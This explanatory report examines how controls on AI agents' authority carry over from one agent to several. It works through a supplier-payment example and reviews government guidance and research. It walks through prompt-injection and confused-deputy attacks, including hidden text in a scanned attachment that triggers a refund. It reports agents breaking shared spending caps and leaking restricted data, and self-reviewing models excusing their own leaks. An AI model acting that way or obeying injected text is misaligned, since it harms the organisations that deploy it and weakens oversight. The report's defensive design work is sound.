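# Single-agent and multi-agent governance of AI authority: which controls carry over

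## What does it mean to govern an AI agent's authority?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool (such as a database, an email account or a payment system) and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a program that answers one prompt and stops does not qualify. The report also distinguishes the model from the harness, the ordinary software around it that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness matters for governance because an owner can put an approval checkpoint there, outside the model.

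Once a system can act, someone has to decide what it may do. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and its authority is what the principal entitles it to do. Authority differs from capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and from permission, which is a technical grant that lets an agent perform a given action on a given resource.

An agent can easily have the capability and permission to do something without the authority to do it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives an example. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply the latest patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent is able to delete the logs and has permission to, so it does, although no one with the right to authorize the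 deletion has done so.

Vocabulary varies between the source documents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses both "authority" and "capabilities" to mean the range of actions open to an agent. By that definition, the patching agent stayed within its authority, which seems wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate calls each agent "a distinct principal", using the term as security engineers do, to mean an identity that can hold keys and permissions rather than the party the agent works for.

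Most of what follows uses the example of a company that pays its suppliers. The company is the principal. At first, one agent does the whole job. It keeps the supplier records, including each supplier's bank account number. It checks invoices and approves them up to 10,000 euros, while a member of staff approves anything larger. Then it releases the payments. The company would not say the agent has authority to change a supplier's bank account because a stranger emailed to ask, but the agent has permission to make that change, since it could not keep the records otherwise. Controls are meant to narrow this gap between permission and authority, or to catch the damage when the agent does something it has permission but no authority to do.

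### Six controls and what each takes for granted

Three recent documents describe the usual controls on an agent or the threats those controls must address. The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of the ten leading risks in agentic applications (2025).

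The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA disagree on how much authority agents should have. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the supplier payments. IMDA accepts agents that make payments, provided a human approves the significant ones.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend all six controls below but don't explain what each depends on. We can find the assumption behind a control by asking what change would leave it in place and working as designed, but protecting nothing.

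Least privilege, the oldest of these controls, means giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA wants the access system to enforce this limit, rather than relying on the agent's instructions, because blocking access to a tool is safer than prompting the agent not to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that credentials should expire when the job ends, and that the system should check permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval left over from start-up.

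In one of IMDA's case studies, permission comes about as close as it can to matching authority. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and dedicated hardware blocks anything outside those terms. But even this design assumes that an agent can bring about only what its own permissions allow. If the company cuts its payment agent off from the bank, the agent can no longer cause a payment.

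A distinct identity lets the owner tell which agent did what. IMDA asks for a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity that can be traced to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and that shows in what capacity the agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate wants owners to keep a registry of agents and refuse access to any agent or key not in it. This approach assumes that each identity stands for one actor with one mandate, so that knowing the identity is enough to know whose decision it was. IMDA acknowledges that current authentication systems are built around a single, unique individual and have trouble when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts its own sub-agents. The OWASP list covers the same weakness in its entry on identity and privilege abuse, which Microsoft summarizes as the exploitation of delegated trust, inherited credentials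 and chains of roles, all of which require a second party.

Human approval means that a person must authorise a risky action before the agent takes it. IMDA would require approval for high-stakes and irreversible steps, such as payments, and for unusual behaviour. The Five Eyes agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

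Approval works only if the request shows the reviewer the whole risky action and the reviewer has the time and understanding to judge it. The second condition is doubtful even with one agent. IMDA warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine that has usually been right, and suggests that owners track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer. These measures can reveal a reviewer who approves everything within seconds and so provides no control.

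Logs are used to trace the cause of an outcome after an agent has acted. The Five Eyes agencies want comprehensive records of what agents do, which tools they use and what the tools return, and they want agents to have no write access to those records. This approach assumes that the cause lies somewhere in the agent's own record. That mostly holds for a single agent, and Reid and colleagues describe finding the responsible agent in that setting as a straightforward matter of record keeping. It is harder to find out why the agent acted as it did, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, and long chains of reasoning produce logs so bulky and repetitive that useful information can get lost in them.

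Testing before deployment is supposed to reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. IMDA suggests checking whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. A good result is informative only if the deployed agent and its conditions are close enough to those tested. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so this assumption is fragile too. It also advises testers to vary whether other agents are present, which suggests that it expects their presence to affect the results.

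The last control is the stop order. IMDA tells owners to prepare ways of taking a malfunctioning agent offline, and the Five Eyes agencies want humans to be able to interrupt a running task and return the system to a known good state. This control relies on the activity stopping when the agent does. If the company switches off its only payment agent, payments stop immediately, except for transfers already with the bank.

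### From one agent to three

IMDA points out that splitting work among agents that each do one job lets the owner set each agent's tools and permissions separately. Its advice on one popular open-source agent is also to avoid a single all-powerful one. Suppose the company divides the payment agent's work among three agents. A records agent edits the supplier records, an approval agent approves invoices up to 10,000 euros, and a payment agent releases payments. A person still approves larger invoices. None of the three agents can do another's job, and the company owns them all (agents with different owners raise further problems).

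Whether these three make up a multi-agent system depends on the links between them. A multi-agent system is two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which this happens as a link, whether it is a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain language, or a file that both can read and write. The payment agent looks up the bank account number that the records agent wrote, so the two are linked even if they never exchange a message.

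Agents can influence one another through shared files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), which summarises the Gradient report, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. They all began trying to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

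An owner can start several instances of the same agent, each with its own context (the instructions and information it is working from). Each running instance is a separate agent, and instances that can affect one another form a multi-agent system. The company's three agents may well be three instances of one model with different instructions and permissions.

Few companies seem to be deliberately building multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of firms up to mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination among agents was rare. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to the next, but often only one is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. However, agents that work for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so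 a company can have a multi-agent system that nobody there decided to build.

### The carry-over test

The obvious way to extend the six controls to the three-agent company is to apply each one to every agent, so that each agent has minimal permissions, its own identity, its own log, and so on. A control carries over if the whole payment process is as secure as the control made it when one agent did the work. The standard is not perfect safety, because several of the assumptions were already shaky with one agent.

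Controls simpler than the six can illustrate the three possible results. Suppose the company has its bank block international transfers from its account for every agent it owns. No combination of those agents can then send money abroad from that account, so the control carries over.

Suppose the company lets its payment agent spend 10,000 euros a day, then starts three instances of it to clear a backlog, each with the same limit. The company could now lose 30,000 euros a day even if every instance obeys its limit. A spending counter shared by all three would bring the maximum back to 10,000 euros, so the spending limit carries over to multiple agents with this addition.

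A control fails when no such addition can make it work and the owner has to replace it. There is reason to expect some failures because, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, examining agents one at a time cannot identify faults that arise between them. A control that consists only of such examinations would miss those faults, however thoroughly the owner carried it out. The Five Eyes agencies take a similar view from a security engineering perspective, saying that analysing components one at a time is insufficient for these systems.

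### Whether any of this is new

Companies have long managed unreliable people by limiting each role's permissions, preventing one person from both starting and approving a large payment, keeping audit trails and checking their suppliers. One could argue that AI agents therefore need no separate approach to governance. Reid and colleagues accept this for much of the problem, writing that organisations can extend these practices to agents rather than invent them again. The Five Eyes agencies likewise want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, though they admit that governance designed for humans does not always carry over to agents.

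Reid and colleagues also hold that governing many agents is different from governing one agent at a larger scale. New kinds of failure appear when agents interact, some failures can't be attributed to any single agent, and one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. They then list ways agents differ from staff. Agents act faster than people can intervene. A flaw in a specification appears in every instance made from it, whereas human workers would at least make different mistakes. Agent identities are short-lived, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter an agent.

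The two positions are compatible because the first compares a group of agents with a group of people, while the second compares a group of agents with one agent. A finance director could agree with both, since running a department involves more than supervising each clerk. It is less clear whether the failures are new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes on the same page that none of the failures is entirely new and that entirely new types of failure emerge. IMDA says only that researchers are still studying how far the risks differ in kind.

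Some controls on human groups work because of how the work is arranged. For example, a database can refuse a request regardless of who makes it. Other controls rely on two colleagues noticing different things, on having time to telephone someone, or on a clerk's fear of losing her job. The company's three agents are arranged like a careful accounts department, with one responsible for supplier records, one for approvals and one for the bank. Copying this arrangement carries over only the protection that the arrangement itself provided, so each control has to be assessed separately.

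## Do permission limits still hold when agents can ask each other to act?

Some of the protection the company had with one payment agent works just as well with three agents, because least privilege still limits what each agent can do directly. The bank accepts instructions only from the payment agent's key, so the records agent cannot release a payment itself, whatever anyone writes to it.

Giving every running instance its own identity also carries over, at least while one company issues all the identities. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish even two instances made from the same specification, and advise against shared credentials. If 20 instances used one key, the company could not cut off one without cutting off the other 19.

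Enforcing limits in ordinary software outside the model becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. A persuasive message may change what a language model does next, but it doesn't change which keys a bank's software accepts.

All of this concerns what an agent does with its own permissions. Least privilege also assumes that an agent can cause only what those permissions allow, which is no longer true once it can get another agent to act.

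### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, either with its own permissions or by way of other agents. The name is slightly misleading, since it measures reach rather than entitlement. Write P(A) for the actions that agent A's own permissions allow, and R(A,B) for the actions that A can get agent B to take, including any that B can obtain from agents further along. Then A's effective authority is

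E(A) = P(A) ∪ R(A,B) ∪ R(A,C) ∪ …

with one R term for each agent that A can influence directly. R(A,B) is usually only part of what B can do, because B may turn down some requests and software may block others.

In the payment company, the records agent's permissions cover only edits to supplier records. Suppose a stranger emails it a request to register a new supplier, and sends the company an invoice for 9,000 euros. The records agent creates the supplier with the stranger's bank account. The approval agent approves the invoice because it is under 10,000 euros and matches a supplier on file. The payment agent then looks up the account number and pays the approved invoice. The company had made sure that no agent could both create a payee and pay it, but the agents together did both while each stayed within its permissions.

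So the records agent's effective authority includes payments of up to 10,000 euros per invoice to any account it enters. It doesn't include larger payments if the staff member who approves them would notice that the supplier's record is only a day old. The records agent only wrote to a file that the other two agents relied on, and never asked for a payment. The stranger, who has no permissions, gained much of the same effective authority by being able to email the records agent.

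An owner can work out effective authority by following the links. That is easy with three agents, but 20 agents that can all message one another have 380 one-way links (20 × 19). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this arrangement as the hardest to audit. The R terms are also uncertain, because they depend on how a model will respond to a message that nobody has written yet. A cautious owner would assume that A can get B to do anything B has permission to do, unless a check outside the model prevents it.

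A single agent can also combine its permissions harmfully. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that access systems typically evaluate each request without regard to earlier ones, so an agent may reach a prohibited outcome through a series of permitted actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to read files and send email can leak a file. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as one way attacks on agents differ from attacks on plain language models. With one agent, though, the owner can see all the permissions that could combine on a single list, whereas three agents have separate lists that can each look harmless.

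### Limits that add up

The company needed to limit the total its payment agents could spend, but it capped each agent at 10,000 euros a day instead. Three agents could therefore spend 30,000 euros a day between them, and 20 could spend 200,000.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested agents that had both individual limits and a shared one. In their simulated customer-service department, five agents (for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, but the customer's total for the quarter was not supposed to exceed 40 dollars. The agents could look up what the customer had already received, but a shared cap that agents have to remember to check is closer to an instruction than a limit. They broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least two of the six runs with each of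 the ten language models tested. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

The simplest remedy is to divide the cap among the agents. Twenty agents with 500 euros a day each can never spend more than 10,000 a day between them. But then no agent can pay a 600-euro invoice, even on a day when the other 19 spend nothing.

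A shared spending counter, enforced by software outside the models, avoids this problem, but it has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if the company has spent 6,000 euros of a 10,000-euro daily limit and two agents each request 4,000 at the same moment, both may see 4,000 remaining, and the total reaches 14,000. A shared counter also makes every payment wait for a single component, and one busy or compromised agent can use up the day's budget for everyone.

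Ma and colleagues found that the shared cap could be repaired. One AI agent diagnosed the failure from a run's records, another rewrote the workflow's controls, and a third reviewed the changes. In 20 new runs, all with the same model, no customer's total exceeded the cap. However, a fresh audit reported other problems in nine of those runs, one of them unconfirmed.

The owner also has to decide which spending to add up when checking a limit. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its approval threshold, and they recommend checking the total that all agents spend with each supplier. The payment company has the same gap, because four invoices from one supplier for 7,500 euros each would never reach the employee who approves anything over 10,000.

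### The confused deputy

In the stranger's fraud, agents with legitimate permissions used them for someone who had none. Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. In his example, users of a shared computer could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the directory that held the operator's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

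Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which language-model agents work for a state revenue department in India. An intake agent reads citizens' complaints, a department agent looks up the file and drafts a reply, and an action agent can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. One citizen attaches a scan with text that the model can read but people cannot see, saying that the department has settled the matter and should issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. The intake agent includes this in its summary. The department agent treats the summary as part of the file and asks the action agent for the refund. The action agent issues it because it has permission to do so. The department agent and the action agent are both confused deputies, though neither has malfunctioned.

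The programmers of Hardy's compiler could find the line of code that opened the wrong file. A language-model agent instead decides what to do by reading text, and a sentence from a stranger's attachment looks the same as one from the agent's principal, especially after another agent has paraphrased it. According to Reid and colleagues, developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to assume an upstream message is authorized. They also describe a variant in which an agent without a permission creates a new agent that has it and delegates the action to that agent.

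Permission limits can fail even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues ran 90 simulations in which an assistant asked a better-informed specialist agent for help on behalf of someone with limited access. For example, an assistant might ask the human resources agent to confirm a colleague's situation. Restricted information reached the requester in 70 runs. The specialist had a channel for checking what the requester could see, but never used it for that purpose. One model disclosed restricted information in one of its nine runs, while four did so in all nine.

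The details suggest the models were guessing at what was confidential. In the 30 runs about human resources, colleagues' pay never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21. Anyone would expect pay to be secret, but the specialist needed to know what this particular requester could see, and the delegated request did not include that. *MasDrift* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such cases, argues that earlier evaluations focused on attackers and harmful inputs and did not test whether ordinary delegation preserves the limits the user set.

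### Narrowing authority at each step

The most common proposal is that authority should narrow whenever one agent delegates to another. In Darapaneni and colleagues' version, the software that hands over a task grants only the requested permissions that the sending agent also holds, and records those it removed. *CAPMAS* (2026) extends the principle to the whole chain, so that an agent may use only the privileges that every participant holds. In the refund case, the department agent never had the right to issue a refund, so it can pass on permission to update the file but not to pay. This works even if no software detects that the hidden text is an attack.

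Applying the narrowing rule to requests would also block legitimate refunds. When the department owes a citizen 5,000 rupees, its agent still has no payment right to pass on. Similarly, the payment company's approval agent cannot release payments, so if the rule applied to its requests to the payment agent, the company would never pay anyone. The company could give the right to pay to whichever agent starts the chain, but that would restore the all-powerful agent it wanted to avoid.

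A better solution is for a person to grant the right to act, and for agents to pass that grant along with the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that the authority at every step be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. The company could issue a grant for each supplier that fixes the account number and a maximum amount, which agents could pass along but not alter. The stranger's new supplier would then receive nothing until a member of staff had issued a grant for it. Issuing grants would take more staff time as the number of suppliers grew.

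Narrowing permissions also depends on correctly identifying what the task requires. Some access tokens can lose permissions as agents pass them on but never gain any. *CAPMAS* notes that such tokens prevent escalation but don't guarantee least privilege, because they can't determine which privileges a request in ordinary language requires. Its own design derives the permissions from the user's words, so misreading them could give the whole chain the wrong limits.

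Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how much narrowing might reduce the risk of requests that exceed the sender's authority. If each handoff has a probability ε of carrying such a request, the probability of at least one over k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 8%, this is 22.1% for three handoffs and 48.7% for eight. If narrowing catches 95% of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16%, and a check on the final action that catches 90% of the remainder reduces it to 0.32%.

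These rates are invented for illustration. The formula also assumes the handoffs are independent, which would be false if an attacker controlled the document that started the chain. It still shows why an owner should prefer short chains. Narrowing has no effect on drift, where agents gradually reinterpret the goal while staying within their authority. Under the book's assumptions, drift would affect about a third of tasks with eight handoffs.

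Most owners who want permissions to narrow at handoffs will have to build that themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues compared five popular frameworks for building agents, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none enforces narrowing at handoffs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the idea as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

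### Checking again at the moment of action

The Australian Signals Directorate advises checking permission at every request, not only at start-up, and this advice also applies to groups of agents. Reid and colleagues add that a fresh check is especially necessary after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

Whether permission limits hold depends partly on whose authority the software checks. Darapaneni and colleagues want it to check the acting agent's own authority and ignore the requester's. On its own, this rule would have let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file, because the compiler had permission to write to it. The rule stops a confused deputy only if the agent's "own authority" means the narrower permissions granted for the current task, rather than everything the agent can do on other occasions. Ma and colleagues repaired the disclosure failure more directly, by carrying the original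 requester's permissions through to the specialist. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the requester, and the agents still answered the request every time.

The system in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* passes permissions and budgets down the chain of agents, narrowing them along the way, and compares each request with earlier actions. The checks are fast, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer. The loss of usefulness is more serious. In tests on 949 pairings of an ordinary task with a malicious instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the system lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. A company might accept that loss for payments but not for booking meeting rooms.

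Muruaga also proves that the system blocks prohibited combinations of actions, but the proof assumes that the owner has listed all of them and that the system admits requests one at a time. Someone at the payment company would have to anticipate the combination "create a payee, then pay it" and list it.

Revoking a permission in the middle of a task is harder still. Suppose the company discovers that its approval agent has been accepting fake invoices, and withdraws the agent's permission. The payment agent still has a queue of invoices that the approval agent already approved. If the software checks permissions only at the start of each task, those payments will go through. Reid and colleagues say that a revocation must interrupt agents already at work.

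In the refund example, each delegated grant lasts 900 seconds, so software that doesn't check whether a grant has been withdrawn could honour it for up to 15 minutes after withdrawal. Shorter grants reduce this delay but need more frequent renewal. Checking the grant's status before every action removes the delay, but then no agent can act while the permission service is down. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists bounded authority for each agent and revocation at any point in the chain among the requirements for safe delegation. It finds no widely deployed system that fully meets these requirements for agents that delegate to one another. Revocation can also leave work half finished, and any helper agents the revoked agent started may keep running.

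### Six invariants

Darapaneni and colleagues gather most of these controls into six invariants, meaning conditions that a system of agents must always satisfy. They picture an agent's authority as a stack, with the agent's identity at the bottom and, above it, the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the effects it may cause. At a handoff, any layer may shrink but none may grow.

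| Invariant | Does a single agent need it? | What does a group add? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation: a model's output, the decision to act on it and the action itself have separate controls | Yes | Nothing |
| Identity and narrowing: every agent has a verifiable identity and no more authority than its delegator | Yes, for identity and the limit set by its principal | Narrowing between agents |
| Enforcement: software checks every action against the acting agent's authority | Yes | The rule that a more powerful agent's request confers no extra authority |
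| Handoffs: the system narrows and records every transfer of a task and preserves its context | No | The whole requirement |
| Provenance: memories and messages carry a record of their origin | Yes, for documents and memory | The record must survive summaries by several agents |
| Budget and breaker: every loop has limits on steps, spending and time, and a mechanism that stops it | Yes | Nothing as stated, although a group needs shared limits |

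Only the requirement for handoffs is entirely new. A careful owner of one agent would want most of the other requirements too, although some are harder to meet in a group. For instance, the provenance rule would have marked the refund instruction as text from an attachment even after two agents had passed it on. Darapaneni and colleagues note that neither the main protocol for connecting agents to tools nor the main one for connecting agents to each other carries such a record, so the owner has to add it.

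The budget rule has the same flaw as the cap on the 20 payment agents, because a budget for every loop still limits each agent separately. The book recommends shared spending limits in its discussion of fleets of agents, but they are not among the six invariants. A company could give each of the 20 agents a budget of 10,000 euros, satisfy all six invariants, and still lose 200,000 euros in a day.

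### Access to information

Permission to read is also a form of authority, and it is difficult to contain once an agent has used it. When the records agent opens a supplier's price list, the database checks the agent's permission. After that, the prices are ordinary text in the agent's context, and no access list controls whether the agent repeats them. If the agent answers questions from several suppliers, one supplier's prices may appear in a reply to another. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They attribute it partly to developers training most models to talk to one user at a time, not to keep track of what each of several people is allowed to know.

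In an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes a study in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions, so failure to recognise confidential material doesn't seem to be the main problem.

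The presence of other agents may make things worse. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) placed thousands of agents on a simulated social network for a simulated month. OpenAI's models violated privacy 45.30% of the time, compared with 19.95% on an existing single-turn test. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the extra turns and the other agents may not explain the whole gap. Better evidence comes from within the simulation, where agents were eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. Privacy instructions helped, but leakage stayed above 37.8%. Agents processing invoices face different pressures from agents on a social network, so these rates may not apply to a company. But agents' tendency to copy one another's disclosures is worrying for any owner who relies on instructions to prevent leaks.

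*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark that compares single agents with several multi-agent arrangements, records leaks on each internal channel as well as in the system's final answers. Checking only the final answers would miss leaks from one agent to another.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent a separate context for each principal and supplying only the data it is allowed to pass on. In a stricter design, agents work with placeholders, and trusted software inserts the real values after checking that the agents have permission to output them. These measures don't rely on a model's judgment, but they make the agents less useful. An agent that sees only a placeholder for a price cannot notice that the price looks wrong, and one with separate contexts cannot use what it learned from the purchasing team to help the accounts team.

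Like permissions, information can combine across agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* describes attackers who question several agents and piece together a fact that no agent stated. One agent might give the total of an invoice and another the number of units, which together reveal the price per unit. Prompting the models to reason step by step blocked only 31 to 39% of such reconstructions. A filter that examines each reply separately would let both answers through, so the owner would need to track what each outsider has learned from all the agents.

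## Does dividing roles among agents work as it does among people?

The payment company split its work so that no agent could both create a supplier and pay it, but the stranger's fake supplier still got paid. Accounts departments have used the same split for generations, and it usually works well. It failed here partly because the company divided the work badly and partly because agents work together less well than clerks do.

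### The idea of two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock should need two keys where feasible, so that different parties can hold them. An attacker who tricks or bribes one keyholder still can't get in. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. They expected some keyholders to be programs, so the principle isn't limited to people.

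Accountants have their own version, called separation of duty. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought it into computer security in 1987. In their example, buying something takes four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. A different person does each step, and the last person authorises payment only if the other three steps are in order. A dishonest buyer who orders goods that never arrive therefore needs the person recording the delivery to lie too. Security specialists held a workshop in response that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

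Businesses also use a looser rule, dynamic separation of duty, under which any clerk may enter or approve payments but nobody does both for the same payment. Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product for financial transactions that separated duties sensibly while breaking Clark and Wilson's rules. The dynamic rule suits agents because an owner can start any number of instances and have software stop any one from handling two steps of the same payment.

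Clark and Wilson acknowledged that their scheme fails if the people conspire. Conspiring is risky for employees, since a clerk who proposes a fraud to a colleague may lose her job if the colleague reports her. With agents, the scheme can fail even if they don't conspire, because the stranger's email may deceive the second agent for the same reason it deceived the first.

### One agent checking itself

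When a company has only one agent, a person or system outside the agent has to provide the second check. In the original payment company, the employee who approved invoices over 10,000 euros did this. An automated rule could also do it, such as bank software that refuses to pay any account registered within the past week. Asking the agent to review its own work before acting doesn't add an independent check, because the same agent controls both steps.

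Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much worse self-review is than outside review. They had ten models rate actions, such as writing a code patch or forwarding a confidential document, for correctness or risk. A model rated an action either in the same conversation, just after taking it, or in a new conversation where the user presented the same action.

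In one comparison, a model rating patches in a new conversation scored a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. When it rated patches it had just written, this fell to 89% if the rating came in the same reply and 92% if it came in the next. In another setting, the bias toward its own work made a model five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by planted malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Extra reasoning time did not reliably reduce the bias.

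The models judged a patch more leniently when it appeared among their own earlier replies. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause this bias. A second instance of the same model that starts with an empty context therefore avoids the problem, which gives two agents an advantage over one even if they are copies.

The bias shrank or disappeared when the models rated examples from elsewhere. A company that tested its self-reviewing payment agent on old invoices would therefore probably overestimate how well the agent reviews its own work.

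### Four conditions for a real division

An owner with several agents can assign proposing, checking and executing to different agents. Banks call the first two roles maker and checker. In the payment company, the records agent proposes, the approval agent checks and the payment agent executes. Whether this division protects anything depends on whether the agents have separate credentials and evidence, whether one can instruct or reward another, and whether they make errors of judgment on different cases.

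The company separates credentials well. The bank accepts only the payment agent's key, whether the agents are three copies of one model or three different models. The danger is in what the agents share. If they all run under one administrator account that can read every key, anyone who takes over that account has all the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed this in a separate principle, least common mechanism, which is to minimise the machinery that several users depend on.

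The company's mistake was letting all three agents rely on information from the same dishonest stranger. The approval agent checked the stranger's invoice against the supplier record, but the records agent had written that record from the stranger's own email. Replacing the approval agent with a different model would not help, because even a better model could not detect from the same record that it was false.

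As in Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, the approval agent should see the original purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note, neither of which the records agent can edit. To confirm a new bank account, someone could phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract. These checks would have caught the fraud even if all three agents had been copies of one model.

The records agent also shouldn't be able to tell the approval agent what to decide. Suppose supplier records have a notes field, and the stranger gets the records agent to write there that staff have verified the account by telephone and want the first invoice approved quickly. Reid and colleagues observed that agents tend to assume a message from upstream is authorized. A different model might resist this message, but the notes field could still carry others. The company could prevent this by passing along only fixed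 fields, such as the amount, date and account number, but a supplier with an honest reason for an odd invoice would then have nowhere to explain it.

An owner can put pressure on an agent through its instructions and targets, even though the agent has no bonus to lose. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested checked payment histories less often when their performance targets were more demanding. An approval agent with a target for invoices cleared per hour would face the same pressure as a clerk whose bonus depends on the sales team's results.

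A maker can also get approval by asking repeatedly. Suppose the approval agent wrongly accepts a particular bad invoice 5% of the time, and the maker may resubmit it after each rejection. If each judgment is independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A rejection therefore has to stay attached to the invoice until a person clears it.

Only the condition about judgment depends much on which models the company uses. Three copies of one model have the same training, so a fraud that looks normal to one will probably look normal to the others. Different models should do better, but finding out how much better requires testing.

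### How many mistakes later agents correct

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed both and could change the result. Barrak arranged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into eight chains. The questions came from AGIEval (school and university exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic).

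The later agents fixed surprisingly little. Across all eight chains (5,384 attempts), the planners gave 901 wrong answers and about 692 final answers were wrong, a net reduction of 23%. Barrak also reports repair rates for each model in each role, ranging from 1.27% to 10.01%, but does not state what these are percentages of. They seem more likely to be percentages of all questions than of the mistakes available to repair, so they don't show that critics missed nine errors in ten.

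The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at the planner's step and at the end of the chain. The planner's figure is the average across all the chains the model started.

| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all three roles | 40.5 → 22.8 | 11.0 → 11.0 | 28.6 → 28.6 |
| Claude in all three roles | 13.4 → 10.3 | 3.9 → 2.4 | 22.0 → 20.5 |
| Gemini in all three roles | 7.4 → 6.5 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 15.2 → 14.8 |
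| GPT-4o, then Claude, then Gemini | 40.5 → 9.1 | 11.0 → 0.8 | 28.6 → 19.4 |
| Gemini answering alone | 7.6 | 0.8 | 15.6 |

Copies of the same model mostly failed to correct one another. The exception was GPT-4o on AGIEval, where two more passes by the same model nearly halved the errors, so review by a copy is sometimes worthwhile. The mixed chain's improvement may have come from putting the strongest model last rather than from using different models, because Gemini alone did at least as well on all three sets as the chain that ended with Gemini. If so, the company could have skipped the other two models. Testing whether using different models helps would require models that are equally good but make different mistakes.

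Barrak gives much of the credit to a structured handoff between agents, which raised the all-Claude chain's accuracy on PythonIO from 61.42% to 97.64%. This seems doubtful as evidence for dividing roles, because Claude's first answers in the structured chains were already right 96% of the time, compared with 53.54% when it answered alone. Most of the gain therefore came before a second agent saw the answer, and the wording or format of the prompts may explain it.

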